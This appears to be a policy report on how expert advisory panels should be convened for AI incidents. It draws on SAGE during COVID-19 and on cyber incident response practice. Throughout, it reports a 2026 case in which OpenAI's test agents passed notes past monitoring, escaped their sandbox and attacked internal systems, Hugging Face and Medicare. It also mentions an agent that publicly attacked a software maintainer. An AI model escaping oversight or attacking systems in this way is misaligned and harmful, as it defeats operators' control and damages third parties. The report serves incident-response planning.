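Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Vallance and Whitty both disliked it in hindsight. It gave the impression that there was one settled scientific view and that scientists were making the decisions, when ministers were also weighing jobs, schools and public opinion. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase, saying that politicians had considered the advice and then decided for themselves. They did work that way, but most people watching had no way of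 knowing it. Hallett found that the phrase had obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse of scientists.

The public also had little chance to see advice from outside SAGE, which did not cover economics. The Treasury had no ready-made model of what a pandemic or a lockdown would do to the economy. In September 2020 a paper for the chancellor called a proposed short lockdown "catastrophic" without analysing the cost of not having one. In October Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version of SAGE in June, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the skills it needed. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said the uncertainties made reliable predictions nearly impossible. She may be right, but the epidemiologists also faced huge uncertainties and gave ministers ranges.

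SAGE's expertise was narrow at first. Vallance and Whitty chose the early participants, often people they knew had worked on earlier epidemics, and Vallance accepted that this limited diversity. One modeller complained that two London institutions had dominated SPI-M-O. Whitty replied that adding a representative of every group would leave less time to debate the science. The shortage of economists was probably more serious, because even a more varied group of epidemiologists could not have told ministers what closing the pubs would cost.

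Some ministers also had trouble understanding the science they did receive. Vallance wrote in his private notes for July 2020 that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", though he told the inquiry that this was not unique to the prime minister. Ministers regularly confused forecasts, which estimate what will happen, with scenarios, which describe what would happen under certain assumptions. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. When those scenarios did not come true, newspapers and some politicians mistook them for forecasts and attacked the modellers for bad predictions.

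### Overwork

SAGE depended on the goodwill of its outside scientists, most of whom were unpaid and kept their university jobs. Van-Tam recalled days of about 16 hours, seven days a week. The government eventually paid some universities to cover teaching, according to the UK Government's *List of participants of SAGE and related sub-groups*, but Noakes said the money was far less than the time was worth.

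Northern Ireland's experience shows the risk of relying on very few people for advice. Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020 and had no deputy. The department set up its own modelling group only at the end of March, and a group to interpret SAGE's advice for ministers in late April.

### What the inquiry recommended

The inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (July 2024), covered preparation. Hallett found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion before the pandemic and had not challenged it enough, and that groupthink had weakened the advice. She recommended using "red teams", outsiders who attack the assumptions behind a plan. The second report, in November 2025, made four recommendations that directly concern SAGE, and the UK Government (2026) responded to them in March.

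| Hallett's recommendation | The government's answer |
|---|---|
| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the first meeting | Done; their chief scientific advisers will attend at least as observers |
| Keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; improved selection in 2026, with open calls a longer-term ambition |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice, and minutes, as early as possible | SAGE papers as soon as practicable, with exceptions; no specific promise on economic advice |
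| Give advisers standard terms, pay for lost working time, and support | Review by 2027, with guidance on compensating employers |

The government has made the easier changes. It worries that open calls would attract too many applicants to assess and produce a register too big to use in a crisis. That is a fair objection to one very large list, but a weaker one to small calls aimed at gaps, which the government is also considering. The current guidance still leaves economic advice to the Treasury.

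### What carries over to AI

SAGE's most useful feature for an AI incident is that everyone in government knew who would chair it, and that person could call a meeting before ministers had decided there was an emergency. OpenAI had nobody in that position on 27 June 2026, when its monitoring tool first showed agents passing notes. Northern Ireland's experience shows that a chair for AI incidents would also need a deputy who could take over the same day.

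Written questions would matter even more in an AI incident than they did in 2020, because there might be time for only one round. Someone should also tell the panel which options are open. Researchers who assume that a company would never withdraw its main product may not work out what withdrawing it would achieve, just as the modellers neglected lockdown.

SAGE's sub-groups would also work in an AI incident, on a smaller scale. Three or four people could read logs while others work out who depends on the system, and the chair would combine their findings. The second group needs people from outside AI, such as hospital managers or bank regulators, because COVID-19 advice was weakest on the harm shutdowns cause.

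A panel should publish its minutes too, although it may have to leave out details of a security flaw until engineers have fixed it. SAGE's guidance allows for a separate group of security-cleared members whose conclusions stay secret. Even then, publishing the questions, the confidence levels and the names of advisers who agree to be named would make a rival panel less likely to form and make it harder for a company to claim that it had simply followed the experts.

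SAGE's pace in COVID-19 would be too slow for a fast-moving AI incident. Sixty-one days passed between SAGE's first meeting and the lockdown, so a two-day delay to reach a consensus was tolerable. OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems for only about two days. Under current guidance, SAGE is not expected to respond first, partly because eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly. When an unknown chemical or biological agent threatens the public, Britain relies first on ECOSA, a separate arrangement through which the UK Health Security Agency immediately coordinates joint scientific advice. An equivalent for AI, run by people already on duty at a body such as the AI Security Institute, would suit the first hours of an AI incident better than a copy of SAGE.

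The other difference is who holds the evidence. Britain's data were poor in early 2020, but no single organisation controlled access to the evidence. Hospitals reported their patients to public bodies, universities could study samples, and the government could pay for more testing, so SAGE could correct its estimate of the epidemic's doubling time within days as better data came in. A panel advising on an escaped AI agent would usually have to ask the company whose agent had escaped for better data.

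## How does cyber incident response bring in outside experts in the first days?

Cyber incident responders regularly work from evidence on a private company's computers, which SAGE did not have to do. They can often start within hours because the company signed a contract with them in advance, and because governments and companies have already agreed how to rank incidents and who may see which information. Most of these arrangements would suit an AI incident with little change, but the responders are used to looking for intruders, and few of them could explain why a model did what it did.

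### What strangers agree in advance

Many companies pay for a retainer, a contract under which a response firm such as CrowdStrike or Mandiant promises to help when called. The contract sets the price, confidentiality terms, liability and response time, which is often a phone call within hours and investigators on the network within a day or two. Lawyers can spend weeks negotiating these terms, so it's better to do it before an incident. Customers can often use unused retainer hours for drills, so the investigators learn the network and meet the staff. A retainer would probably have saved OpenAI some of the nine days it took to get the METR and Redwood researchers started.

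A severity scale helps people who have never met decide how seriously to take a call. Since 2016, US agencies have had one that runs from 0 to 5. An incident at level 3 is likely to have a demonstrable effect on public safety, national security, the economy or similar interests. Level 5 means an imminent threat to essential services, people's lives or the stability of the government. The levels depend on likely consequences, so an official can choose one before anyone knows the cause.

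This scale can underrate a control incident. When OpenAI's responders found an intruder in the company's internal software on 5 July, they knew of no harm outside the company, so the scale would have ranked the event near the bottom. A scale for AI incidents would have to count what the agent had shown it could do as well as the harm it had caused.

Responders share information under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of response teams. The sender chooses the label, and recipients must ask before sharing the information more widely than the label allows. The examples in the last column are invented.

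| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | A security flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | Transcripts of what the agent did |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it | Traces that customers should look for in their logs |
| GREEN | The wider security community | A description of how the agent got out |
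| CLEAR | Anyone | A statement that the company has stopped the test |

The labels have no legal force and don't protect information from a subpoena. People respect them mostly because anyone who leaks stops getting warnings. That works among security teams who deal with each other all year. A scientist who joins for one AI incident has less to lose, so an advisory panel would need a signed agreement as well.

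Labels don't work for classified information. The US Department of Homeland Security sponsors security clearances for people at companies that run critical infrastructure, so that officials can brief them on a secret threat straight away. Background checks for a clearance usually take months, so an AI researcher could not have got one during the five-day Hugging Face attack.

### Hiring through lawyers

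OpenAI hired CrowdStrike through lawyers, which is common practice in the United States. US law protects communications made to obtain legal advice and work done to prepare for a lawsuit, so a company may be able to withhold the response firm's findings from people who sue it.

This is hard to combine with signing a retainer in advance. The bank Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant when it discovered a data breach in 2019, and its law firm then signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also weakened its case by giving the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. The retailer Target fared better in a 2015 ruling, having run two investigations of its breach, one for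 ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers.

A cautious lawyer will conclude from the Capital One case that fewer people should see the report. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations or write a final report. Some lawyers also insisted on hiring a firm that didn't know the client's network, which removes much of the benefit of having a firm on retainer.

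The same habits could do more damage in AI. Developers train their models in broadly similar ways, so an explanation of why one company's agents attacked a stranger's server may also apply to another company's agents. The public needs some of the same information. But if a developer's lawyers think every extra reader weakens their case in court, they have a reason to keep the findings from an advisory panel, other developers and the government.

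Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, a company can give the federal government technical details of a threat without losing legal privilege. But the Act covers signs of an attack and defences against it, and a transcript of a model's reasoning probably wouldn't always count. The Act also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time.

AI developers use the Frontier Model Forum to share information with each other about weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. A finding that a model can hack would fit easily into these categories, but it is less obvious which one would cover a finding that a model had started hacking without being told to.

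The simplest remedy is probably to run two separate investigations, as Target did. A developer's lawyers could keep theirs private, while a second team gave the panel the logs and a plain account of events. The developer would need to set this up beforehand, because a company that ran only one investigation would find it hard to persuade a court later that it had run two.

### The Unified Coordination Group

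When an attack is too big for the victim and its contractors, the US government can form a Unified Coordination Group. President Obama set out the rules in the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). They apply to a "significant cyber incident", one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Senior committees of the National Security Council can order the government to form a group, as can the council's Cyber Response Group, which coordinates policy on such incidents. Two agencies that regularly take part in the Cyber Response Group can also request one. The government must form one if the attack affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic.

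The directive sets out in advance that the FBI leads on finding and disrupting the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security on helping victims protect and repair their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence. The group may invite companies, foreign governments and non-governmental organisations. It gets no new powers, and each agency keeps control of its own staff, which avoids an argument about who commands whom.

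*Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) also required each agency to prepare by identifying a trained senior executive for this work, keeping a pool of qualified staff and practising. After a group dissolves, the government has 30 days to report on how well it did.

The annex also has a good rule for restarting systems. If an attack on a federal system affects several agencies or services to the public, the agency that owns the system decides when to switch it back on, but the White House budget office and the lead agencies must give that agency a written recommendation, with caveats and conditions. An advisory panel could write the same kind of document for an AI developer that wanted to resume testing. OpenAI had no such outside advice when it restarted its tests on 7 July.

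The SolarWinds breach was the first big test of outside involvement. Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. FireEye, a private security company, found the code while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. On 13 December 2020 CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves. Three days later, according to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, by Congress's auditor, the GAO, the National Security Council activated a group made up of government agencies, even though a company had made the discovery.

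The group's most useful work was finding out how far the attack had spread. Every customer that installed the update was exposed, but the hackers went further with only some of them. According to the White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021), the FBI and the Justice Department quickly cut the worst-case count of non-government victims from 16,800 to fewer than 100. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, gave the public a figure of about 100 companies in mid-February, nine weeks after the group began. That is quick for a hidden espionage campaign, but it would be very slow for an escaped AI agent.

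The government brought private companies into its response to the next incident. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released fixes for flaws in Exchange, its email server software, that hackers were already using. Many of the exposed servers belonged to small businesses with no security staff. The government formed a second group the following week, and the group's leaders first met with private companies on 15 March. Officials chose the companies for their "specific insights" into the incident, according to Psaki and Neuberger (2021), in *Statements by Press Secretary Jen Psaki Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber*. The leaders and companies discussed how many servers were still unpatched and how to count them. At the government's request, Microsoft also produced a tool that a small business could run with one click.

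The White House stood both groups down in April and credited the companies with speeding up the repairs. The government was judging its own work, but Microsoft's one-click tool is decent evidence for the claim, since nobody understood the software as well as Microsoft did. This meant officials had to take help from the company whose flawed product had caused the problem. They could check Microsoft's work because CISA tracked the number of exposed servers itself. A similar arrangement for an AI incident would also need a measurement that doesn't come from the developer.

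The Hugging Face attack would have met the directive's definition of a cyber incident, although officials could have disagreed about whether it was "significant". A medical model that misreads drug doses would probably not count, because nobody has compromised a computer. The system also needs people in place to run it. On 20 November 2026, Rosenzweig (2026) pointed out in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that the country had no National Cyber Director and that CISA had been without a leader since January 2025.

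### Britain's standing centre

In Britain, a permanent body coordinates the response to most serious attacks. This is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC ranks incidents in six categories. Ministers get involved through COBR in the top category, a national emergency, while the police can handle the least serious incidents. In the year to August 2025 the centre dealt with 429 incidents and judged 204 of them nationally significant, so its staff get far more practice than the members of any body that meets only in a crisis.

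The UK's National Cyber Security Centre vets commercial response firms in advance, and victims choose and pay one of them. The centre doesn't send its own staff to every victim. The vetting helps a hospital director who has never hired an incident responder avoid the bad ones. Through a scheme called Industry 100, specialists from companies also get security clearances and work part-time alongside the centre's staff while their employers keep paying them. They therefore already know the centre's people and methods when an emergency starts.

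Britain could copy most of this for AI without a new law. The AI Security Institute could vet researchers who study model behaviour and let developers and victims hire them. But there are far fewer such researchers than cyber responders, and many have ties to the developers.

In 2019 the NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office, which can fine companies for losing personal data, agreed that the NCSC would not give the regulator a victim's details without the victim's consent. The United States had trouble with the same issue.

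### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to study major incidents and recommend improvements. It was loosely modeled on the board that investigates plane crashes. Its members, who began serving in February 2022, came from federal agencies and private companies and kept their other jobs.

The first review covered a serious flaw that researchers had found in late 2021 in Log4j, free software used in a huge number of products. The board reported seven months later that the flaw could stay in systems for a decade or more. The second review looked at the hacking group Lapsus$. The third and most important covered Chinese hackers who had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's online service in 2023. The State Department had noticed the intrusion in detailed logs that it paid Microsoft extra to get.

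Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, reported that the board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft and called its security culture inadequate. The board also caught a false statement, which few outsiders could have detected, in Microsoft's September 2023 explanation of how the hackers probably got the key that let them in. Microsoft had admitted to the board by November that the explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only the following March, after repeated questions. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, credits the review with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell all his staff to put security first.

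Recusals were routine because members came from the same industry as the companies they reviewed. Robert Silvers, the chair, told Lawfare that members had to declare all their assets and income, and that government ethics lawyers checked each member at the start of a review. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because she worked for Google, a competitor, and a handful of others also stepped aside. Greene says the board could bring in extra specialists but could not easily add voting members to replace those who had stepped aside, and wants temporary members for that purpose.

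In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside American telephone networks. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted to cut costs. The board was easy to shut down because it existed by executive order and reported to the department. It was still empty in November 2026, according to *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026).

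### Why responders should not also be reviewers

Greene led the team that drafted the order creating the board, later served on the board, and was a senior CISA official during Salt Typhoon. He thinks the board's closeness to CISA was perhaps the biggest mistake in its design. CISA was helping the telephone companies remove the hackers while the board, which reported through CISA's director, prepared to review what had gone wrong. Victims feared that what they told the responders would reach the reviewers, and Greene spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that companies were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the intelligence agencies than to CISA.

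The board could not compel cooperation, and Greene would give it a limited power to do so. Responders mostly depend on goodwill, so giving them subpoena power could frighten off the victims they are trying to help. He also argues that reviews should wait until an incident is over, because they would distract the people fixing the problem and could make the victims less cooperative.

Aviation investigators start at once, and there is a case for doing the same after an AI incident, because logs may vanish and AI agents may falsify them. But responders can preserve the evidence without judging anyone and give it to investigators later under agreed rules.

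An advisory panel should be part of the incident response. It needs candid answers quickly, so it should promise not to investigate who is to blame and should not report to an agency that punishes companies. The EU's scientific panel has trouble getting candid answers because it advises a regulator, the AI Office, and a developer may tell it only what the company's lawyers approve.

Hanson reports that the bipartisan bill introduced in November would put a new investigations board inside CISA. Senator Markey's bill would instead create an independent one. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress does not pass them.

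### Practising for AI

CISA ran its first AI exercise in June 2024 with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. They spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia responding to a simulated cyberattack on a system that used AI, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The exercise was meant to show what the participants could share and where their response plans fell short. CISA held a second exercise that September and published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. The voluntary playbook contains checklists of what a company should tell CISA about an AI security incident or weakness, and describes what the agency does with the information.

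The exercise and the playbook treat AI mainly as something that hackers attack. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, lists three roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the target, a tool for deceiving people, or a way of making attackers or defenders more powerful. The playbook's definition covers the first role but not the second. None of the three roles describes an agent that acts against its operator's wishes.

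NIST's workshop on 14 May 2026 had a separate session on incidents that AI systems cause. One panel, on who is responsible for what when AI agents are involved, included Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked eight weeks later.

NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) summarises talks by speakers who disagreed about how much incident response has to change for AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, argued that AI incidents need the same planning as any others, applied to new equipment. James Perry of CrowdStrike said that existing methods weren't designed for AI systems, whose activity is short-lived and often goes unlogged. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity said that the usual stages still apply but each has a specific gap.

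Saul is right about the planning, but his own examples show where it gets difficult. Responders may have to choose between stopping an agent halfway through a task, going back to an earlier version of the model, or cutting off a document store that other systems rely on. The engineers who understand the model may never have taken part in an incident response.

NIST plans to update its incident response guidelines and may develop new material for model developers. It has published such guidelines since 1991, so it has much more to build on for attacks against AI than for misuse and malfunction, which Raunak and Cihon proposed as a separate project. The government's AI Action Plan also mentions "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that response teams take to a victim's site, but a kit won't help much unless someone on the team can interpret a transcript.

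### Finding an intruder and explaining a model

A cyber responder wants to know who got in, how they did it, what they took and whether they are still there. These questions matter in a control incident too, and someone with ten years' experience of intrusions will answer them better than an AI researcher, because an escaped agent uses stolen passwords and unpatched software much as a human hacker does.

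A company that has shut out a human hacker can usually leave the hacker to others, but a company whose own agent broke out still has the agent and probably wants to keep using it. Once responders have closed the hole, someone still has to judge whether the model will look for another way out, whether related models would do the same, and whether something in the task triggered the behavior. OpenAI's responders skipped that step in early July.

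The proposed institutions could repeat this mistake. According to Johnson, the technical staff of Markey's board would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts. The list isn't complete, but it includes no one whose job is to study how models behave.

Such a specialist could run the AI attacker again, which is impossible with a human hacker. If the company has kept the exact version of the model and its instructions, tools and settings, researchers can put it back in the same situation a few hundred times in a sealed environment and count how often it tries to escape. They can then change one thing, such as replacing an impossible task with a possible one, and count again. A first round might take a few hours if the environment already exists.

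Lambros argued in a talk that forensic work on AI agents fails unless the company had captured, before the incident began, what investigators need to reproduce events. A retainer for AI incidents should therefore list the records the company must keep and name a specialist in model behaviour alongside the response firm. Otherwise the investigators may arrive on time but find that the model no longer exists in the form that caused the incident.

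## What has to be settled before an AI incident for a panel to meet within hours?

Cyber response firms arrive quickly because their customers have already signed a contract. An advisory panel similarly needs terms of reference, settled in advance, that specify which questions it answers, whom it advises, what it may see and when it disbands. It also needs a roster of experts who have already agreed to be called at short notice. No government or developer appears to have published either for AI incidents, so anyone drafting them has to borrow from other fields and learn from what went wrong in 2026.

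### Who may call the panel, and on what signs

Britain's chief scientific adviser can call SAGE before ministers have met. The chair of an AI panel should have the same power, as should the decision-maker and a deputy who can act when the chair is unreachable. It is less obvious whether a developer's staff or a victim should have it. If only the developer's chief executive can activate the panel, the chief executive can keep it from meeting. But if anyone can, the experts will be called in for trivial complaints. A reasonable compromise is to let outsiders phone the person on duty, as Hugging Face could then have done on 16 July, and let that person decide whether to activate the panel.

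Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) proposes that governments' emergency powers should start automatically when predefined conditions are met. This would avoid waiting for a hesitant minister, but someone would still have to judge whether the conditions are met. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement over this can itself block action. The terms should therefore say that reasonable suspicion that they are met is enough.

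A tired engineer must be able to recognise the signs without knowing the cause. The American definition of a control incident is a poor trigger because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent, which can take hours to find out. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) leaves intent out of its criteria because responders can rarely determine it early. Similarly, countries must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO) whether the cause is natural or deliberate.

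Gomez and colleagues wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. The most useful one for a panel covers three events that trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm:

- a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- someone copies out a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model;
- the developer loses control of a system.

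The idea comes from the WHO's rules, under which a single case of smallpox must be reported. Gomez and colleagues think it is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage.

They then applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, asking at which step each would have triggered escalation and on what evidence, and varied the details. Five incidents would have led to escalation and two to a lower-level alert, and three would have been discarded. The method worked best for single events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool. It led only to an alert in the case of an AI agent that had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code. That may be right for an international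 response, but a specialist in model behaviour would probably have wanted to hear about it the same day. The test was small, and the people who wrote the criteria also judged the results.

Their third trigger, loss of developer control, would have covered the intruder that OpenAI found on 5 July if the responders had not mistaken it for a software flaw. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes an earlier and simpler sign. Before releasing a system, its developer would write down the claims it relies on to consider the system safe for national security. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours. A similar rule for tests would have worked well in 2026. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sealed environment, but around 26 May, six weeks before the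 attack, staff saw evidence that neither condition held.

Other published signs would work less well for deciding when to call the panel. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Researchers can track these over months, but the panel should judge whether a model is scheming, rather than the engineer who has to call it. Legal thresholds are mostly met too late. California's law uses figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and one of the EU's tests for computer failures at financial firms is whether the disruption has lasted more than 24 hours.

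Some harms are always occurring, so a trigger based on harm alone would always be on. OpenAI, for example, has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. This would work for detecting a faulty model in hospitals, where some dosing errors always occur and a sudden rise would be the warning sign.

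### False alarms and late starts

Setting the threshold for convening the panel too high makes it start late, while setting it too low wastes the time of the engineers who have to brief it, and eventually the experts stop answering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handles about four nationally significant incidents a week. Professors with other jobs couldn't meet that often, so a panel with that workload would need permanent staff.

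Suppose, to use invented figures, that a meeting costs $40,000 in people's time and that starting a day late in a serious incident costs $4 million. For a single event, meeting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a serious incident is above 1%. But a panel that always met at 1% would have about 99 false alarms for every serious incident, and the calculation leaves out how that would affect the experts' willingness to come.

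Having a few people screen alerts before convening the panel works better than convening it whenever an alert crosses a single threshold. Suppose a developer has 100 worrying alerts a year, two of them serious. If eight experts met for three hours on every alert, they would spend 2,400 person-hours. If two people on duty reviewed each alert for an hour and passed the ten worst to the panel, the total would be 440 person-hours. One meeting in five would then concern a serious incident, provided that both serious alerts were among the ten.

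The weak point is the on-call staff's judgment. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at the right alert and advised that there was no need to stop the run. One safeguard is to let either of the two people on duty activate the panel without the other's agreement. If each would miss one serious incident in five, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss one in 25. Colleagues with the same briefing tend to make the same mistakes, so the real rate would be higher. The two should come from different fields, and someone else should recheck a random sample of the alerts they dismiss.

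### Whom the panel advises, and whether it can stop anything

The panel should advise one named person. In a control incident inside a company, that person is at first the executive who can stop the model. If the harm spreads outside the company, a minister may need to take over, and the panel's terms should specify when. The government and the company should always get the written advice at the same time. One panel should serve both, even though two would be simpler in principle, because two would compete for the same few experts and the engineers would have to brief each of them. The decision-maker should also have to tell the panel, in a sentence or two, what they did, because SAGE's scientists seldom found out what decision-makers had done.

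Advisers need the right to raise questions that nobody has asked them. For example, the limits that OpenAI set for the METR and Redwood researchers left out the Medicare break-in. A panel that could add any question might lose focus, so the decision-maker should be able to refuse a question, and the minutes should record the refusal.

It is harder to say whether a panel should ever be able to order a pause. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes two ways of stopping AI systems. Circuit breakers work automatically, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, and suit accidents in which systems interact too fast for people to follow. Escalating measures suit an AI system that is working against the people trying to contain it. Officials authorise each step and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The most extreme step is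 shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, which could harm billions of people.

Neither approach lets advisers trigger the measures themselves, and neither should. A circuit breaker has to act before a panel could meet, and only elected leaders could reasonably decide to cut off a country's power. But the choice between the two approaches depends on whether the system is malfunctioning or resisting, and how long to keep the measures in place depends on verification, which Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out. A panel's judgement would be most valuable on these points.

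There is a good case for one narrow power, a short hold on restarting tests. A developer could agree by contract not to resume the same test after a control incident until the panel has met or 48 hours have passed. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, two days after finding the intruder, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. A hold would delay the company's work without affecting customers. The power should not extend to a service that people rely on, because the panel would then have to consider patients' lives and company revenue, and experts who expect blame for a shutdown tend to bias their estimates.

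Governments may lack the power to act on a panel's advice. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, argued in September 2025 that British ministers could not force AI companies to share information or restrict access to a model in an emergency. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote its report, told TIME that officials who needed to act within hours might pull levers "not really attached to anything". The report's 34 proposals include giving ministers both powers. For now, if a British panel recommended withdrawing an American model, the government would have to rely on the company to agree.

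### How long it sits and when it publishes

The panel should lapse after a fixed time, perhaps seven days, unless the decision-maker or the chair renews it. The WHO's temporary recommendations during health emergencies similarly expire after three months unless the director-general extends them. OpenAI took ten days to shut down every version of its research model, so a seven-day panel would have needed one renewal. When the panel closes, it should give its notes to whoever investigates the incident.

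The terms should also set the publication date, because during an incident there is always a reason to wait, as there was for SAGE in early 2020. A reasonable default for AI would be two weeks after the panel closes or 30 days after activation, whichever comes first. Details of a security flaw could wait until it is fixed. The developer could request deletions, but the chair should decide on them and disclose how much was removed.

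In a control incident, the government or the company can usually announce straight away that a panel is meeting. When the danger is deliberate misuse, the announcement might warn the attackers, so the chair needs discretion to delay it.

### Who sits on it

The best evidence on what decision-makers want to know comes from exercises at RAND. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran the same scenario in four two-hour sessions in 2025. A total of 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, acted as the senior members of the US National Security Council. They first heard that a cyberattack of unknown origin had hit vehicles, drones, water and power systems and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents nobody controlled had carried out the attack and were spreading.

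In every run, the players' response depended on who had launched the attack. They wanted to confront China if it was responsible and cooperate with China if a rogue AI agent was. They also asked which systems they could shut down selectively, what the economic side effects would be, and whether more attacks were coming. In two runs they discussed how the public would react, including whether people might start destroying machines themselves.

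AI researchers alone could not answer all of that. The core panel should have about six people, including the chair, because everyone has to speak in a short call. The chair can add others as the incident requires.

| Expertise | What the panel needs this person to judge | When to call |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Whether the model would try again, and whether related models would | At once |
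| Security | How the attacker got in, and whether it is still there | At once |
| Computing infrastructure | Where a copy could be running, and what else a shutdown would cut off | At once |
| Law | What the developer may share, and who can order a shutdown | At once, by phone |
| The affected sector | Whether hospitals or banks, for example, can manage without the system | When anyone depends on it |
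| Public behaviour | How people will respond to a warning or a sudden loss of service | Before any public warning |

If the incident involves a faulty medical model, the hospital expert belongs in the core of the panel and the security expert can join later. The panel also needs a link to the intelligence agencies, because researchers can recognise a model from transcripts but can't tell from them whether a foreign state was behind the incident.

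### Rota, clearance and contracts

Incidents can happen outside office hours. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the 27 June alert on a Saturday, the agents' traffic brought down the internal software on Independence Day, and the 19 July alert came at 5:03 a.m. San Francisco time on a Sunday.

Two pairs of duty advisers could cover all 24 hours without anyone working through the night, with one pair on call in London from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. and the other in California from noon to midnight, local time. If each person served one week in six, the rota would need 24 people, half of them specialists in model behaviour. A single country could manage with 12 people, but they would have to take calls overnight. Every core role on the panel also needs a deputy, and a panel that sits for more than a day needs a second shift.

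Most of the evidence would be a company's confidential information rather than state secrets, so most members need only sign a confidentiality agreement. Two or three should hold security clearances, and they should apply for them long before an incident.

The contracts should all use one standard text that settles pay, the employer's permission to leave work at short notice, confidentiality, indemnity and the disclosure of outside interests. If 30 experts each signed a separate confidentiality agreement with each of five developers, lawyers would have to negotiate 150 agreements, whereas a common agreement would need 35 signatures.

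Members also need a way to talk that doesn't run through the developer's network, such as phone calls using a printed list of numbers, which costs nothing to prepare. Players in one of the RAND runs warned that a rogue agent might have compromised ordinary communications. OpenAI's agents did get deep into the company's own systems, though that kind of breach seems unlikely in most incidents.

### A standing panel, a roster or an ad hoc group

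| | Standing panel | Roster | Ad hoc group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The EU's scientific panel | Britain's register of SAGE experts | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
| Main strength | Members know each other and the rules | The chair can match experts to the incident | Anyone may be invited |
| Main weakness | May lack the right expertise, and members have other jobs | Goes out of date | Every agreement starts from nothing |
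| Likely time to a first meeting | Hours, if it has a duty rota | Hours, if contracts exist | Days |

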